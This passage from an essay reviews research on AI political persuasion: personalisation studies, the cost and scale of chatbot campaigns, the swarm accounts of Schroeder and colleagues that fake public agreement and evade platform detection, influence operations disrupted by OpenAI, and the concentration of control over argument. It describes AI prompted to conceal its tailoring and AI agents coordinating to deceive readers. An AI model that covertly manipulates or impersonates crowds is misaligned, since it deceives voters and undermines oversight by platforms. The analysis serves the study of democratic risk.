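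People noticed the personalisation, but it had less effect than one might expect. As the days went by, they felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, whether or not it knew anything about them. In a final task, personalisation didn't make them accept more of the AI's impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this was one of many comparisons and may be due to chance.

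After the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. But the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions to personalise replies may have caused the difference. This is a problem for other studies too. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to hide that it was tailoring its messages, so the extra instruction, rather than the tailoring, may have weakened them.

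The chatbot in the five-day study wasn't trying to change anyone's opinion, so the results show only whether personalisation makes people trust and rely on a chatbot more. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues describe, did find that memory made people more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool. A persuader might be able to use that, especially over months.

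Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, did try to change opinions. They gave 2,877 Americans a questionnaire about their moral values, then had GPT-4o talk to half of them about transgender rights in terms meant to match those values. On a 100-point scale, this group afterwards felt 4 to 5 points warmer towards transgender people than people who had no conversation. A week later the difference was no longer reliable.

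It is unclear whether the matching helped, because nobody had an untailored conversation. GPT-4o also did less matching than the researchers intended. It put the most weight on fairness in about nine out of ten conversations, including many with people who cared more about loyalty or respect for authority. People felt about 5 points warmer when it used both of their main values than when it used neither. But Crabtree and colleagues didn't assign the quality of the match at random, and matching someone's values may be easier when the conversation is already going well.

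People seem to respond better to an AI that shares their opinion than to one that shares their personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a topic, such as whether space exploration is worthwhile, with an AI that was either extroverted or introverted and either for or against. People found the AI more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little effect, and introverts trusted the introverted AI less.

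A chatbot that agrees with someone about space exploration and football can't easily change her mind about either, but it might gain her trust and then use that trust to influence her views on taxes. Eder and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this would work, because it lasted a few minutes and covered one topic per person.

### Harms that need no extra persuasive power

Personalised messages could do harm even if they were no more persuasive than ordinary ones. Suppose the tram campaign's chatbot tells a shopkeeper that the parking spaces on her street will stay, and tells the cyclist next door that a bike lane will replace them. Both vote for the tram, and at least one will be let down. If the council hasn't decided about the parking yet, a fact-checker who saw only one conversation might find nothing wrong with it.

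Politicians made contradictory promises long before AI, but they had to know what they were promising. A campaign might tell a chatbot to be persuasive and address each person's concerns. The chatbot could then promise each person whatever they seemed to want, and the campaign might never find out.

A message that only one person has seen is also hard to rebut. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting a false claim and reporting it. If 10,000 people read the same claim, somebody will almost certainly report it, and the other side can then answer it in public. If each of the 10,000 reads a different false claim, they will report about ten, and roughly 9,990 will go unanswered. Real messages would overlap more, since a chatbot tends to reuse its best arguments, but the other side would still see only a small part of what voters had heard.

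Targeting can harm people by leaving them out. A bank's chatbot might mention its cheapest loan only to customers whose names and postcodes suggest they are white. Everything it says may be true. The customers who hear about the loan have no reason to complain, and the others don't know it exists.

Personalisation can harm privacy before anyone sends a message. Salvi and colleagues list studies in which software inferred personal attributes even from the pictures people liked on Flickr. Someone who has told nobody about her politics or illness may object to a campaign inferring either, whatever it does with the information.

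Personalisation may also encourage people to reveal more about themselves. In the five-day study, people shared more personal details each day, and the number rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, though people in that group didn't rate their conversations as any more intimate than the others did. On average, that group shared about 3.3 details per conversation compared with 3.0 for the others, a small difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

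### Personalisation or secrecy?

Fitting a message to a person is not wrong in itself. A good doctor explains an operation differently to a pianist and a footballer, and a wheelchair user has good reason to want to hear about a tram's ramps before its ticket prices. *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025) even models targeted campaigning as a process through which voters learn about their own preferences.

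Two of the harms, contradictory promises and claims that opponents can't answer, come mainly from secrecy. If campaigns had to publish every message and describe who received it, contradictory promises would be much riskier. No journalist could read a million conversations, but a language model could search them for promises about parking. Opponents could also find out what voters had heard and reply to it. Personalisation makes the secrecy possible, because a campaign can't hide a leaflet from its opponents if it sends the same one to every house in town.

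Telling only the recipient is a much weaker remedy. In the experiments, the AI usually concealed what it was doing. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of Salvi and colleagues' paper, includes the prompt that told GPT-4 never to reveal that it knew anything about its opponent. But disclosure might not have made much difference. Matz and colleagues told some people that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities, and this had no detectable effect on their preferences. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political adverts and found that the targeted adverts were still more persuasive. A warning could still be useful, because a shopkeeper who knows that the chatbot says different things to different people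 can ask the cyclist next door what it told him.

Publishing the messages would reveal the bank's discrimination but would not by itself end it. Publishing would also make the loss of privacy worse. If a campaign has written a letter for a nurse who is behind on her rent, anyone who reads the letter in a public archive may be able to work out who she is and what she owes.

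## Scale: cheap volume, limited attention and automated crowds

On the scale account, AI is dangerous because it produces messages so cheaply, even if they are generic and no more convincing than a person's. A group that once published ten posts a day can now publish ten thousand. Even if each post changes very few minds, the effect adds up across enough readers.

Synthetic content has become cheaper to produce. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from Columbia SIPA's Institute of Global Politics, describes such content as prevalent on most social media sites and says that much of it is made to grab attention or rank high in search results. ("AI slop" is a common name for cheap, mass-produced synthetic content.) The effect of this content on opinion depends on how many people see it.

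### Reach and persuasiveness

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that most persuasion experiments leave out how many people a message reaches, which matters more than how persuasive it is. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An average message that reaches a huge audience will therefore usually have more total effect than a highly persuasive one that reaches a typical audience.

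Two more things matter: how much of the effect lasts, and what people would have read or heard otherwise. Together they give a rough formula:

total effect = (reach × effect per person × share that lasts) − what would have happened anyway

Suppose a chatbot raises support for a policy by 13 percentage points among the 5,000 people who talk to it, and a post raises support by half a point among a million readers. If we leave aside the last two terms, the chatbot wins over 650 people and the post 5,000. The post wins over more people because it reaches 200 times as many, even though the chatbot is 26 times as persuasive per person.

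Fading could reverse this result. About a seventh of AI's effect remained several months after the contest with expert persuaders. If the same share of the chatbot's effect lasts here, about 93 of its 650 converts will remain. The chatbot would then do better than the post only if less than 2% of the post's effect lasted.

The last term is easy to forget. If the 5,000 people would otherwise have talked to a canvasser, who would have won over 350 of them, the chatbot adds 300. If the campaign's staff would have written an equally good post themselves, using AI saves some wages but doesn't change any more minds.

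AI multiplies messages, but people have only so much time to read them. Tappin's argument, which implies that numbers matter more than skill, may therefore support the scale account less than it seems to. For example, a town forum might get 1,000 posts a day, 10 of them from a tram campaign. A resident who reads 50 posts a day, picked at random, sees one from the campaign every other day on average. If the campaign uses AI to write 100 posts instead, its share rises from 1% to about 9%, and she sees four or five a day. If everybody else then uses AI to write ten times as much too, the campaign's share falls back to 1%. She still reads only 50 posts a day, so she again sees one from the campaign every other day.

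Real platforms favour posts that get a reaction rather than picking posts at random, and most posts get hardly any reaction. This makes volume useful in a different way, because each post is another chance at a rare hit. If one post in 10,000 becomes very popular, a campaign that writes 100 has about a 1% chance of a hit, while a campaign that writes 100,000 can expect about ten. That only works if the posts are different enough to count as separate chances and the platform doesn't remove them as spam.

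### The price of a persuaded voter

Political scientists have tried to estimate what it costs to reach voters. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, first receiving a message and then accepting it. In two experiments with 10,417 people, they found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos once people were exposed to them. In the first experiment, both raised support for a pro-immigration policy by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later.

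They then tested how much it costs to get somebody to talk to a chatbot. They bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, tried again with a $1 reward, and worked out the price of recruiting through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. For comparison, they estimated the cost of unskippable YouTube video adverts.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
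|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through adverts | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through adverts offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

(A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who supports the policy. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how anyone voted.)

Running the chatbot cost only about five cents per conversation, and nearly all of the $3.68 total went on finding someone to talk to. Making the chatbot cheaper would therefore hardly help. Even if it had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen only from $74 to $73. Automation saves more when it replaces paid staff. A person earning $15 an hour who spent 12 minutes on each conversation would add $3 to its cost, so using the chatbot instead would cut the total by a bit under half.

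The apparent finding in the table that chatbots are better value than adverts depends on a very uncertain assumption about how much of an advert's effect in a study would survive in real life. Unlike people in a study, who have to watch the video, people on YouTube may look away. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate the share that would survive, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used 1% because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion.

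With their other figures, if a share *x* of the effect survives, the cost per persuaded voter is

$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × *x*) = $1 ÷ *x*.

If 1% of the adverts' effect survives, this gives $100, but at the median of 14% it gives about $7. Adverts become cheaper than all three kinds of chatbot recruitment once slightly more than 2% of their effect survives. Discounting the adverts' effect is reasonable, but a fair comparison would also discount the chatbot's. Its figures include no such discount, even though Chen and colleagues noticed that people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people who arrived through Meta.

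Chatbots do better in this comparison with newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven later models on 19,145 people. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and a campaign video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved people by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video from an earlier study. The chatbots were about 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as the videos. The researchers measured persuasion only straight after the conversation, but if the 2.3-fold advantage lasted, the cheapest chatbot would cost about $21 per persuaded voter, which is a fifth of the pessimistic figure for adverts and three times the median one.

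A chatbot campaign is also limited by how many people will talk to the chatbot. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would gain roughly 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advert offering $1, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 new supporters. A month of YouTube adverts would reach about 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters, again on the pessimistic assumption. The Meta and YouTube campaigns would therefore each win over about one person for every 2,000 who see an advert. The chatbot is far more persuasive than an advert in real life, but more than 99% of the people who see the advert for it never talk to it.

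This limit wouldn't apply to a persuader that people already talk to. The main chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, and whoever controls one of them doesn't need to buy adverts to start a conversation.

### Who gains from cheap production

If attention is the main constraint, cheap production should matter most to groups that previously struggled to produce content. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will still read little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve on a large scale. They think AI will do more to help organisations with few resources produce content and track what others are posting.

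A national party already employs people to write its posts, so AI saves it some salaries. Three retired residents who oppose a tram line gain much more. With AI, they can get through the council's 200-page plan in an evening, answer it point by point and put out a leaflet in four languages. A small foreign intelligence unit with poor English gains just as much. But AI doesn't give any of them an audience, so we should expect many more groups to produce political material and most of them to reach very few people.

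This weakens one version of the argument about scale, in which a single actor drowns out all the others. If everyone can produce more, no one's share of attention necessarily rises. An actor could still gain share if it turns volume into reach more efficiently than its rivals, perhaps because it is willing to pretend to be thousands of different people.

### AI swarms and false agreement

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, think that AI makes such a pretence much easier. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

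- They keep lasting identities and memories.
- They coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond.
- They need very little human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeat similar messages on a fixed schedule, and platforms catch them by looking for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. In a swarm, one account might be a retired nurse who has chatted about gardening for a year before she mentions the tram, and another a student who complains about bus fares, each with its own slang and posting times. The swarm could also test many versions of a message and spread the one that got the best response.

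The accounts don't need good arguments, because people judge an idea partly by how many others seem to accept it. A swarm might post the same conclusion in several communities that normally disagree, worded to suit each one, and use its accounts to like one another's posts. A reader then sees what appear to be left-wing students and conservative pensioners reaching the same view independently. She becomes more inclined to adopt it, and if she repeats it to her friends, she adds to the support that the swarm faked.

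This takes few accounts in a small community. Suppose 100 people regularly post on a town forum, with 30 for the tram and 70 against. Adding 41 AI accounts in favour creates an apparent majority of 71 to 70. The town may have 20,000 inhabitants, but most never post, so nobody on the forum can see what they think.

Judging by what others think is often sensible. If 100 residents guess what the tram will cost, their average will probably be closer than most of their individual guesses, because some guess too high and others too low. This works only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, then *n* guesses are worth about

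*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 100 guesses are worth about 17. If one operator decides what all 100 accounts say, the correlation is 1 and they are worth a single guess. A reader who takes them for 100 separate people will give their opinion far too much weight, even though her way of reasoning would be fine in an honest crowd.

Parts of this have already happened, but the most worrying parts are still predictions. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues) reported in October 2026 that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

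| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI writes persuasive messages suited to different audiences | Observed in experiments |
| Simple bots repeat messages to fake agreement | Observed in real campaigns |
| A state-backed campaign publishes more with AI without losing credibility | Observed in one campaign |
| AI agents coordinate and adapt to feedback | Observed in simulations |
| Autonomous swarms run large influence operations | Projected |
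| People mistake a swarm for public opinion and change their views | Projected |
| Trust in elections, courts and other institutions falls as a result | Projected |

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect people and AI to run operations together before AI swarms run them alone. People would supply strategy, local knowledge and trusted accounts, while AI would translate, vary the messages and maintain fake identities.

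The lack of evidence for swarms is only mildly reassuring, since a good swarm would be hard to find. But it could not hide completely, because readers will only see agreement if many accounts push the same view, and platforms can look for that pattern. However, a real protest movement can produce the same pattern when thousands of strangers suddenly say similar things, so a platform that removes every instance will silence some real movements.

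Platforms also have mixed motives for removing fake accounts. These accounts inflate the activity figures on which platforms' revenue depends, but users may leave if they encounter too many bots. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to keep the problem at a tolerable level instead of eliminating it.

The least certain step is whether seeing false agreement changes people's minds. Much of the evidence that AI persuades people comes from fact-filled conversations, which persuade by a different process, and in one field experiment eight weeks of covert persuasion changed opinions very little. Researchers could test the effect of false agreement directly by showing people the same forum with and without the fake accounts. They would also need to check whether people who suspect that some accounts are fake start to ignore real agreement too.

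### Harms that the formula misses

Counting readers can also understate the effect of a false crowd, because some readers influence more people than others. About 36% of people in the African region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, which limits how many people a swarm there could reach directly. But Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that those who are online include many of the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders who shape national debate. A radio presenter could stop a fake outcry from spreading further by checking it first, but if the presenter mistakes it for public opinion and discusses it on air, it reaches people who have never been online and cannot see the suspicious accounts behind it.

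Volume can hurt people without persuading anybody. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could cheaply harass politicians, journalists and whistleblowers, adjusting the abuse to how each target responds. Suppose a thousand AI accounts threaten one local reporter until she stops covering the tram contract. The formula gives a total effect of zero, because the messages reached one person and changed nobody's opinion of the tram, but the whole town has lost her reporting.

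A large volume of AI posts might also push people towards accounts they already recognise. If readers and ranking software rely more on follower numbers and verification badges, celebrities and large organisations will draw attention away from ordinary users. The result could be better or worse than before, depending on whether people turn to careful newspapers or to celebrities who know nothing about the subject.

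### Influence operations so far

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, posted heavily on Twitter during its 2016 campaign. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its content, and later research found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Posting ten times as much would mostly have shown more posts to the same people, unless the extra posts had also reached a different audience. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency depended on human staff, who were expensive and slow to adapt, and that spreading distrust was also one of its aims. AI could remove the dependence on human staff, but it is less clear that it would widen the audience.

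Recent operations have used AI without relying much on volume. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two campaigns whose accounts OpenAI banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* names them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

The Russians behind Dark Clark set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people who wrote much of the centre's published research and apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. But they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence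 Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation's impact as Category 5 out of 6, higher than any other operation it had disrupted.

Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation with the invented journalists, got further by placing articles in outlets that already had audiences than by producing comments in bulk, though the comparison is rough. Its operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. They also used it to polish long articles, which they pitched to editors. Outlets published almost 100 of these between July 2025 and October 2026, and one outlet had almost two million followers on Facebook. That is six or seven articles a month, which a couple of human writers could have managed.

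A large effort can still fail to find an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake institute, supposedly based in Israel, with a website full of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. The campaign appears to have reached relatively few people.

OpenAI concluded that the two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier. This fits what Nyhan and colleagues expect. However, OpenAI can only see operations that use its models. It would miss a swarm run with an open-weight model on the operator's own computers, which is probably how a careful operator would run one. The known cases may therefore be the less automated ones.

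Hackenburg and colleagues write that some covert operations and political campaigns now reportedly go beyond posting and use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. Their sources include Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models.

### Text messages in American campaigns

Cheap volume may matter most in texting. American campaigns already reach voters with billions of text messages each election cycle. Volunteers can answer those who reply, and these exchanges have measurably affected voters' behaviour. But volunteers can answer only so many people, and AI removes that limit in the medium where it is most persuasive.

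Suppose a campaign texts five million people at three cents each, and 1% of them agree to a conversation. Volunteers handling ten conversations an hour would need 5,000 hours to talk to these 50,000 people. A chatbot could do it in one evening for about $2,500, at the five cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid. If the conversations had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the campaign would gain 2,500 supporters for $152,500, or $61 each. That is close to the cost of recruiting people through adverts, and nearly all of the money is again spent on getting people's attention.

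A campaign that was going to send those texts anyway, to raise money or remind people to vote, would pay to get people's attention either way. Its only extra cost is the $2,500 for the conversations, or $1 per new supporter.

These numbers are only illustrative, and people who reply to a campaign's text may be mostly loyal supporters or people asking it to stop. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a July 2026 NPR report on AI in political texting and a case study by the company Convos on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Neither replaces an experiment in which a campaign randomly assigns voters to receive replies from AI, from volunteers or from nobody, then compares the groups' turnout and their views a month later. The comparison should include everyone the campaign texted, because counting only those who replied would omit the people it failed to reach.

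## Concentration: a few actors controlling public argument

A campaign that can answer every voter's text message gains an advantage only if its opponents can't do the same. According to the concentration argument, AI will give a few actors so many such advantages that they decide which arguments most people see. This would be a problem even if all their messages were true and none were manipulative.

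### The Sophistry Argument

McKenna develops a detailed version of this worry, called the Sophistry Argument. The sophists of ancient Greece taught the art of arguing for money, and their name now suggests people who will argue any case for a fee. Chatbots are similar in that they will argue whichever side a user requests. ChatGPT, for example, will argue that eating meat is wrong if asked, and will argue the opposite just as readily.

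A person who argues for something usually believes it, or at least has to look as if she does. A chatbot has nothing at stake. McKenna doesn't think this is bad in itself, because people with a stake in an argument sometimes lie to win it. The problem is what a nearly unlimited supply of hired arguers could do to public debate:

1. On most disputed questions there are good arguments on several sides.
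2. Nobody can think of them all alone, so people depend on friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks to supply them.
3. AI can supply arguments in bulk, without the time and labour that people need.
4. Only a few companies have the money, skills and infrastructure to build such AI.
5. So a few actors could decide the balance of arguments that people meet on any question.

In a healthy public debate, people would hear a representative sample of arguments, with the main ones from every side and the weaker ones in proportion. The few actors in step 5 could distort that sample without meaning any harm. Suppose a company honestly believes that trams are good for towns, and trains its chatbot to give people true reasons for building them. Residents lose the chance to find out why others disagree, even if the company is right. If it is wrong, everyone who relies on the chatbot makes the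 same mistake, while a dozen newspapers would probably not all get the same thing wrong.

McKenna also considers John Stuart Mill's view that someone who knows only her own side of a question doesn't understand even that side. If AI did most of a society's arguing, perhaps nobody would understand the other side. McKenna is undecided, since it is unclear why people would stop arguing for themselves just because a machine can do it too.

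The first two premises are hard to dispute, but it is hard to agree on what a representative sample would contain. Someone who distrusts vaccines may think a chatbot is biased if only one in ten of its arguments is sceptical, while a doctor may think one in ten is too many. McKenna expects disputes like this to make persuasive AI another thing political opponents fight over.

The third premise doesn't lead to domination as easily as it seems to, because ten thousand versions of an argument still make the same point, and people have limited time to read them. AI can also argue for either side. A resident who has heard only the case for the tram can ask a chatbot for the best case against it and get it in seconds. Before chatbots, she would have had to find an opponent who could explain it well. Used this way, AI gives people a more representative range of arguments. The comparison with sophists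 is therefore most worrying if AI systems all argue for one side, or if people rarely ask to hear the other.

### Who can build a persuasive AI

The fourth premise is the easiest to test, and it looks weak. A campaign can download an open-weight model and train it to persuade, without the enormous resources needed to build a leading model from scratch.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Ergo, from Amazon. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

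These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers sometimes train models on public test questions, deliberately or not.

Even a ten-month lag may matter little for persuasion, because extra training computation makes a model only slightly more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study, a small Llama model that can run on a good home computer matched a version of GPT-4o.

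The evidence that open-weight models can beat expert persuaders is less direct. All the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with debaters and canvassers were closed commercial models. But one was GPT-4o, from 2024, and the best open-weight models now score well above it on general tests, so they would probably beat the experts too.

Not everyone has the computing power to run a large model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and had to stop accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of capacity. Publishing the model's files would let other organisations run it, but only on computers that they own or rent. The need for computing power is a modest obstacle to using AI for persuasion. At the five cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, a million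 conversations would cost $50,000, which a political party could easily afford.

Open-weight models come from a small number of companies, which could stop releasing them. But the companies can't take back the models people have already downloaded, and those are good enough to persuade. Many people can therefore already use a persuasive model, even though few companies can build the best ones.

### Users and suppliers

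Even if many people can use persuasive AI, power might still flow to those who use it on the largest scale. This is one of two ways Hackenburg and colleagues think the technology could consolidate influence. Large corporations, political campaigns and states already spend heavily on changing people's minds. They could replace the professional persuaders they employ for text-based campaigns with AI that is more effective, and so widen their lead over everyone else.

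Even if everyone had equal access to AI, power could instead go to the companies that supply it, because they decide which positions it will argue for. Suppose two campaigns use the same model to talk to every voter. If it moves people by 13 points for either side, the effects cancel out. If the developer has made it reluctant to argue for one side, and it moves people by only 10 points for that side, the other side gains 3 points on average. Equal access makes the developer's preference more important here, because the campaigns don't differ in any other way.

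The disadvantaged campaign could switch to another model. If the next best one moves people by 12 points, switching cuts the gap from 3 points to 1. The quality of the alternatives therefore limits a developer's power over campaigns. Open-weight models can impose this limit even if few campaigns use them, since the developer knows its customers could leave.

This protection works only if the campaign notices the problem. To check, it could randomly assign volunteers to talk to one of the two models, with both arguing for the campaign's side. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the campaign would need about 2,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. The test would cost about $12,000 at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues calculated for Prolific. Three retired residents could not afford that as a national party easily could.

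Ordinary users have even less protection. Someone who asks a chatbot about the tram isn't looking for the most persuasive model and has little reason to compare its answer with another chatbot's, especially if they don't suspect that the chatbot's operator is secretly steering what it says.

### Control of the route to readers

A campaign can download an AI model in an afternoon, but it still has to buy or build an audience. *Believe Me*, an essay about journalism and AI, argues that control of the "last mile" between information and readers matters more than access to AI, which most people already have.

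News organisations used to largely control how information reached the public. They chose what to cover and how, and could tell a true story about immigration from the point of view of overstretched city services or of refugees. But each usually published one version, which its rivals could read and criticise. Rivals can't check an AI system in this way if it writes a different version for every reader.

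Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, also expect technology companies to gain more control over public debate. Google, Facebook, TikTok and Twitter already decide what billions of people see, but real people make most of it. A chatbot writes its own answers, which depend on its training and on instructions from the company that runs it. If people get much of their news from chatbots, Jackson and Woolley argue, technology executives' influence over public debate will grow and become harder to see. A Spanish version of the essay, *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia*, appeared in 2026.

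Control can also become concentrated when other suppliers of arguments disappear. The Institute for New Economic Thinking reports that the number of people working in the US newspaper industry fell by 70% between 2006 and 2021, to 104,290. AI didn't cause this decline, which came before ChatGPT, but Jackson and Woolley warn that AI summaries could further reduce newspapers' readership and income. *The New York Times* has sued OpenAI for using its articles, and many people expect a settlement in which OpenAI pays for them. Local papers have much less power to negotiate such payments.

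This matters for the second premise of the Sophistry Argument, that people depend on others for their arguments. A chatbot can summarise a newspaper's report that the tram contract went to the mayor's cousin, but it won't interview the clerk who saw the paperwork. If the paper closes, the strongest argument against the contract may never enter public debate, even if no one floods the town with AI-written posts.

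Efforts to keep AI persuaders out could also strengthen the companies that control distribution. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms and messaging services already check who their users are, and expect these checks to become stricter as AI improves. Stricter checks would make it harder to run a swarm of fake accounts, but they would also give platforms more say over who can take part in public debate, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

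Chatbot companies compete with one another and with search engines, newspapers and friends. A person who uses three sources with different owners is harder to mislead than someone who relies on one, but the advantage is smaller if all three draw on the same model.

### Can persuasive AI help small groups?

Cheap persuasion could also spread power more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. In a column for GeekWire, Etzioni asks whether power over AI is growing faster than access to it.

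People have long had a similar disagreement about computers in general. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes romantics, who believe that computing and democracy advance together, and others who believe that new technologies always serve the powerful first. For computing's first half-century, the romantics seemed to be winning the argument. But the share of humanity living in democracies has fallen from almost half in 2016 to just over a quarter. Computing may have had little to do with this decline, but the decline does show that better technology doesn't guarantee more democracy.

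An episode from 2017 gives some support to both sides. The US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing "net neutrality", the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Jackson and Woolley write that it received 22 million, about a third from automated accounts that telecommunications companies had created and about another third from a single computer science student. Cheap automation let one student submit about as many comments as the companies did. It also made the comments a poor guide to public opinion.

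Honest persuasion would be a better way for small groups to compete, but whether AI helps them depends on how we measure its effect. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters. A tram company can afford to talk to 6,000 of them, and a group of residents who oppose the tram can talk to 1,000. Without AI, the company's professionals move the people they talk to by 8.3 points, as the elite debaters did in the contest with AI, and the residents move theirs by 4.7 points, as the ordinary online workers did. With AI, both sides move people by 12.9 points. Assume that opposing effects cancel.

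| | Voters the residents reach | Residents' share of all persuasion | Company's average lead across the town (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 1,000 | 9% | 4.5 |
| Both use AI | 1,000 | 14% | 6.5 |
| Both use AI, and the residents reach more people | 4,000 | 40% | 2.6 |

If both sides adopt AI and talk to the same number of people as before, the residents' share of the persuasion rises, because AI makes up for their lack of skill. But the company's lead also grows, because AI makes every conversation more effective and the company holds six times as many. Votes depend on the lead rather than the share, so the residents are worse off than if nobody had AI.

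The volunteers do better only if AI also helps them reach more people. In this example, they need to talk to about 2,500 voters instead of 1,000 just to return the company's lead to its earlier size. That is possible if they were previously short of time, but much harder if they couldn't find enough people willing to listen, because the company can outbid them for adverts. The company may also use AI to reach more people itself.

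This calculation leaves out other ways small groups can benefit. A charity, for example, may not have a direct opponent. If AI helps it raise more money, it doesn't matter that a larger charity has also become more persuasive, unless they compete for the same donors.

### What a dominant persuader would want

Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model in *Polarization by Design* to argue that a single actor who could shape public opinion cheaply may prefer a divided public to one in which everyone agrees with that actor.

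The model describes an elite, meaning a group that governs but needs majority support for its policies. There are two possible policies, and the one the elite wants can change from one period to the next as circumstances change. In each period:

1. The elite finds out which policy it wants.
2. It can pay to change the share of the public that supports that policy.
3. If support is above 50%, the policy goes ahead and the elite gains a benefit. At exactly 50%, the elite can choose either policy.

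Small changes in public opinion cost little, but the cost grows faster than the size of the change. One example is the cost function *kx*², where *x* is the change in support as a fraction of the public and *k* measures how expensive persuasion is. Better AI lowers *k*.

In the last period the elite has no future to think about. It pays to bring support up to 50% if this costs less than the benefit, and otherwise does nothing. It never goes beyond 50%, since that would cost more and gain nothing. Suppose the benefit is 1 and 35% of people support the policy the elite wants, so it needs another 15%:

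| *k* | Cost of reaching 50% | What the elite does | Lowest support from which paying is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 × 0.15² = 2.25 | Nothing | 40% |
| 25 | 25 × 0.15² = 0.56 | Pays to reach 50% | 30% |

The last column is 50% minus 1/√*k*. When persuasion costs a quarter as much, the elite can profitably overcome a public twice as far from an even split.

In earlier periods, the elite can gain by spending money to shrink its own majority, because it may want the opposite policy later. Suppose *k* is 25, two periods remain, 60% of people support the policy the elite wants now, and there is a 50% chance that it will want the opposite policy next time. If it does nothing now and its preference changes, it will have to pay 25 × 0.1² = 0.25 to bring opinion to an even split, so its expected cost is 0.125. If it instead reduces support to about 57% now, its expected total cost falls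 to about 0.08, of which it pays about 0.03 immediately.

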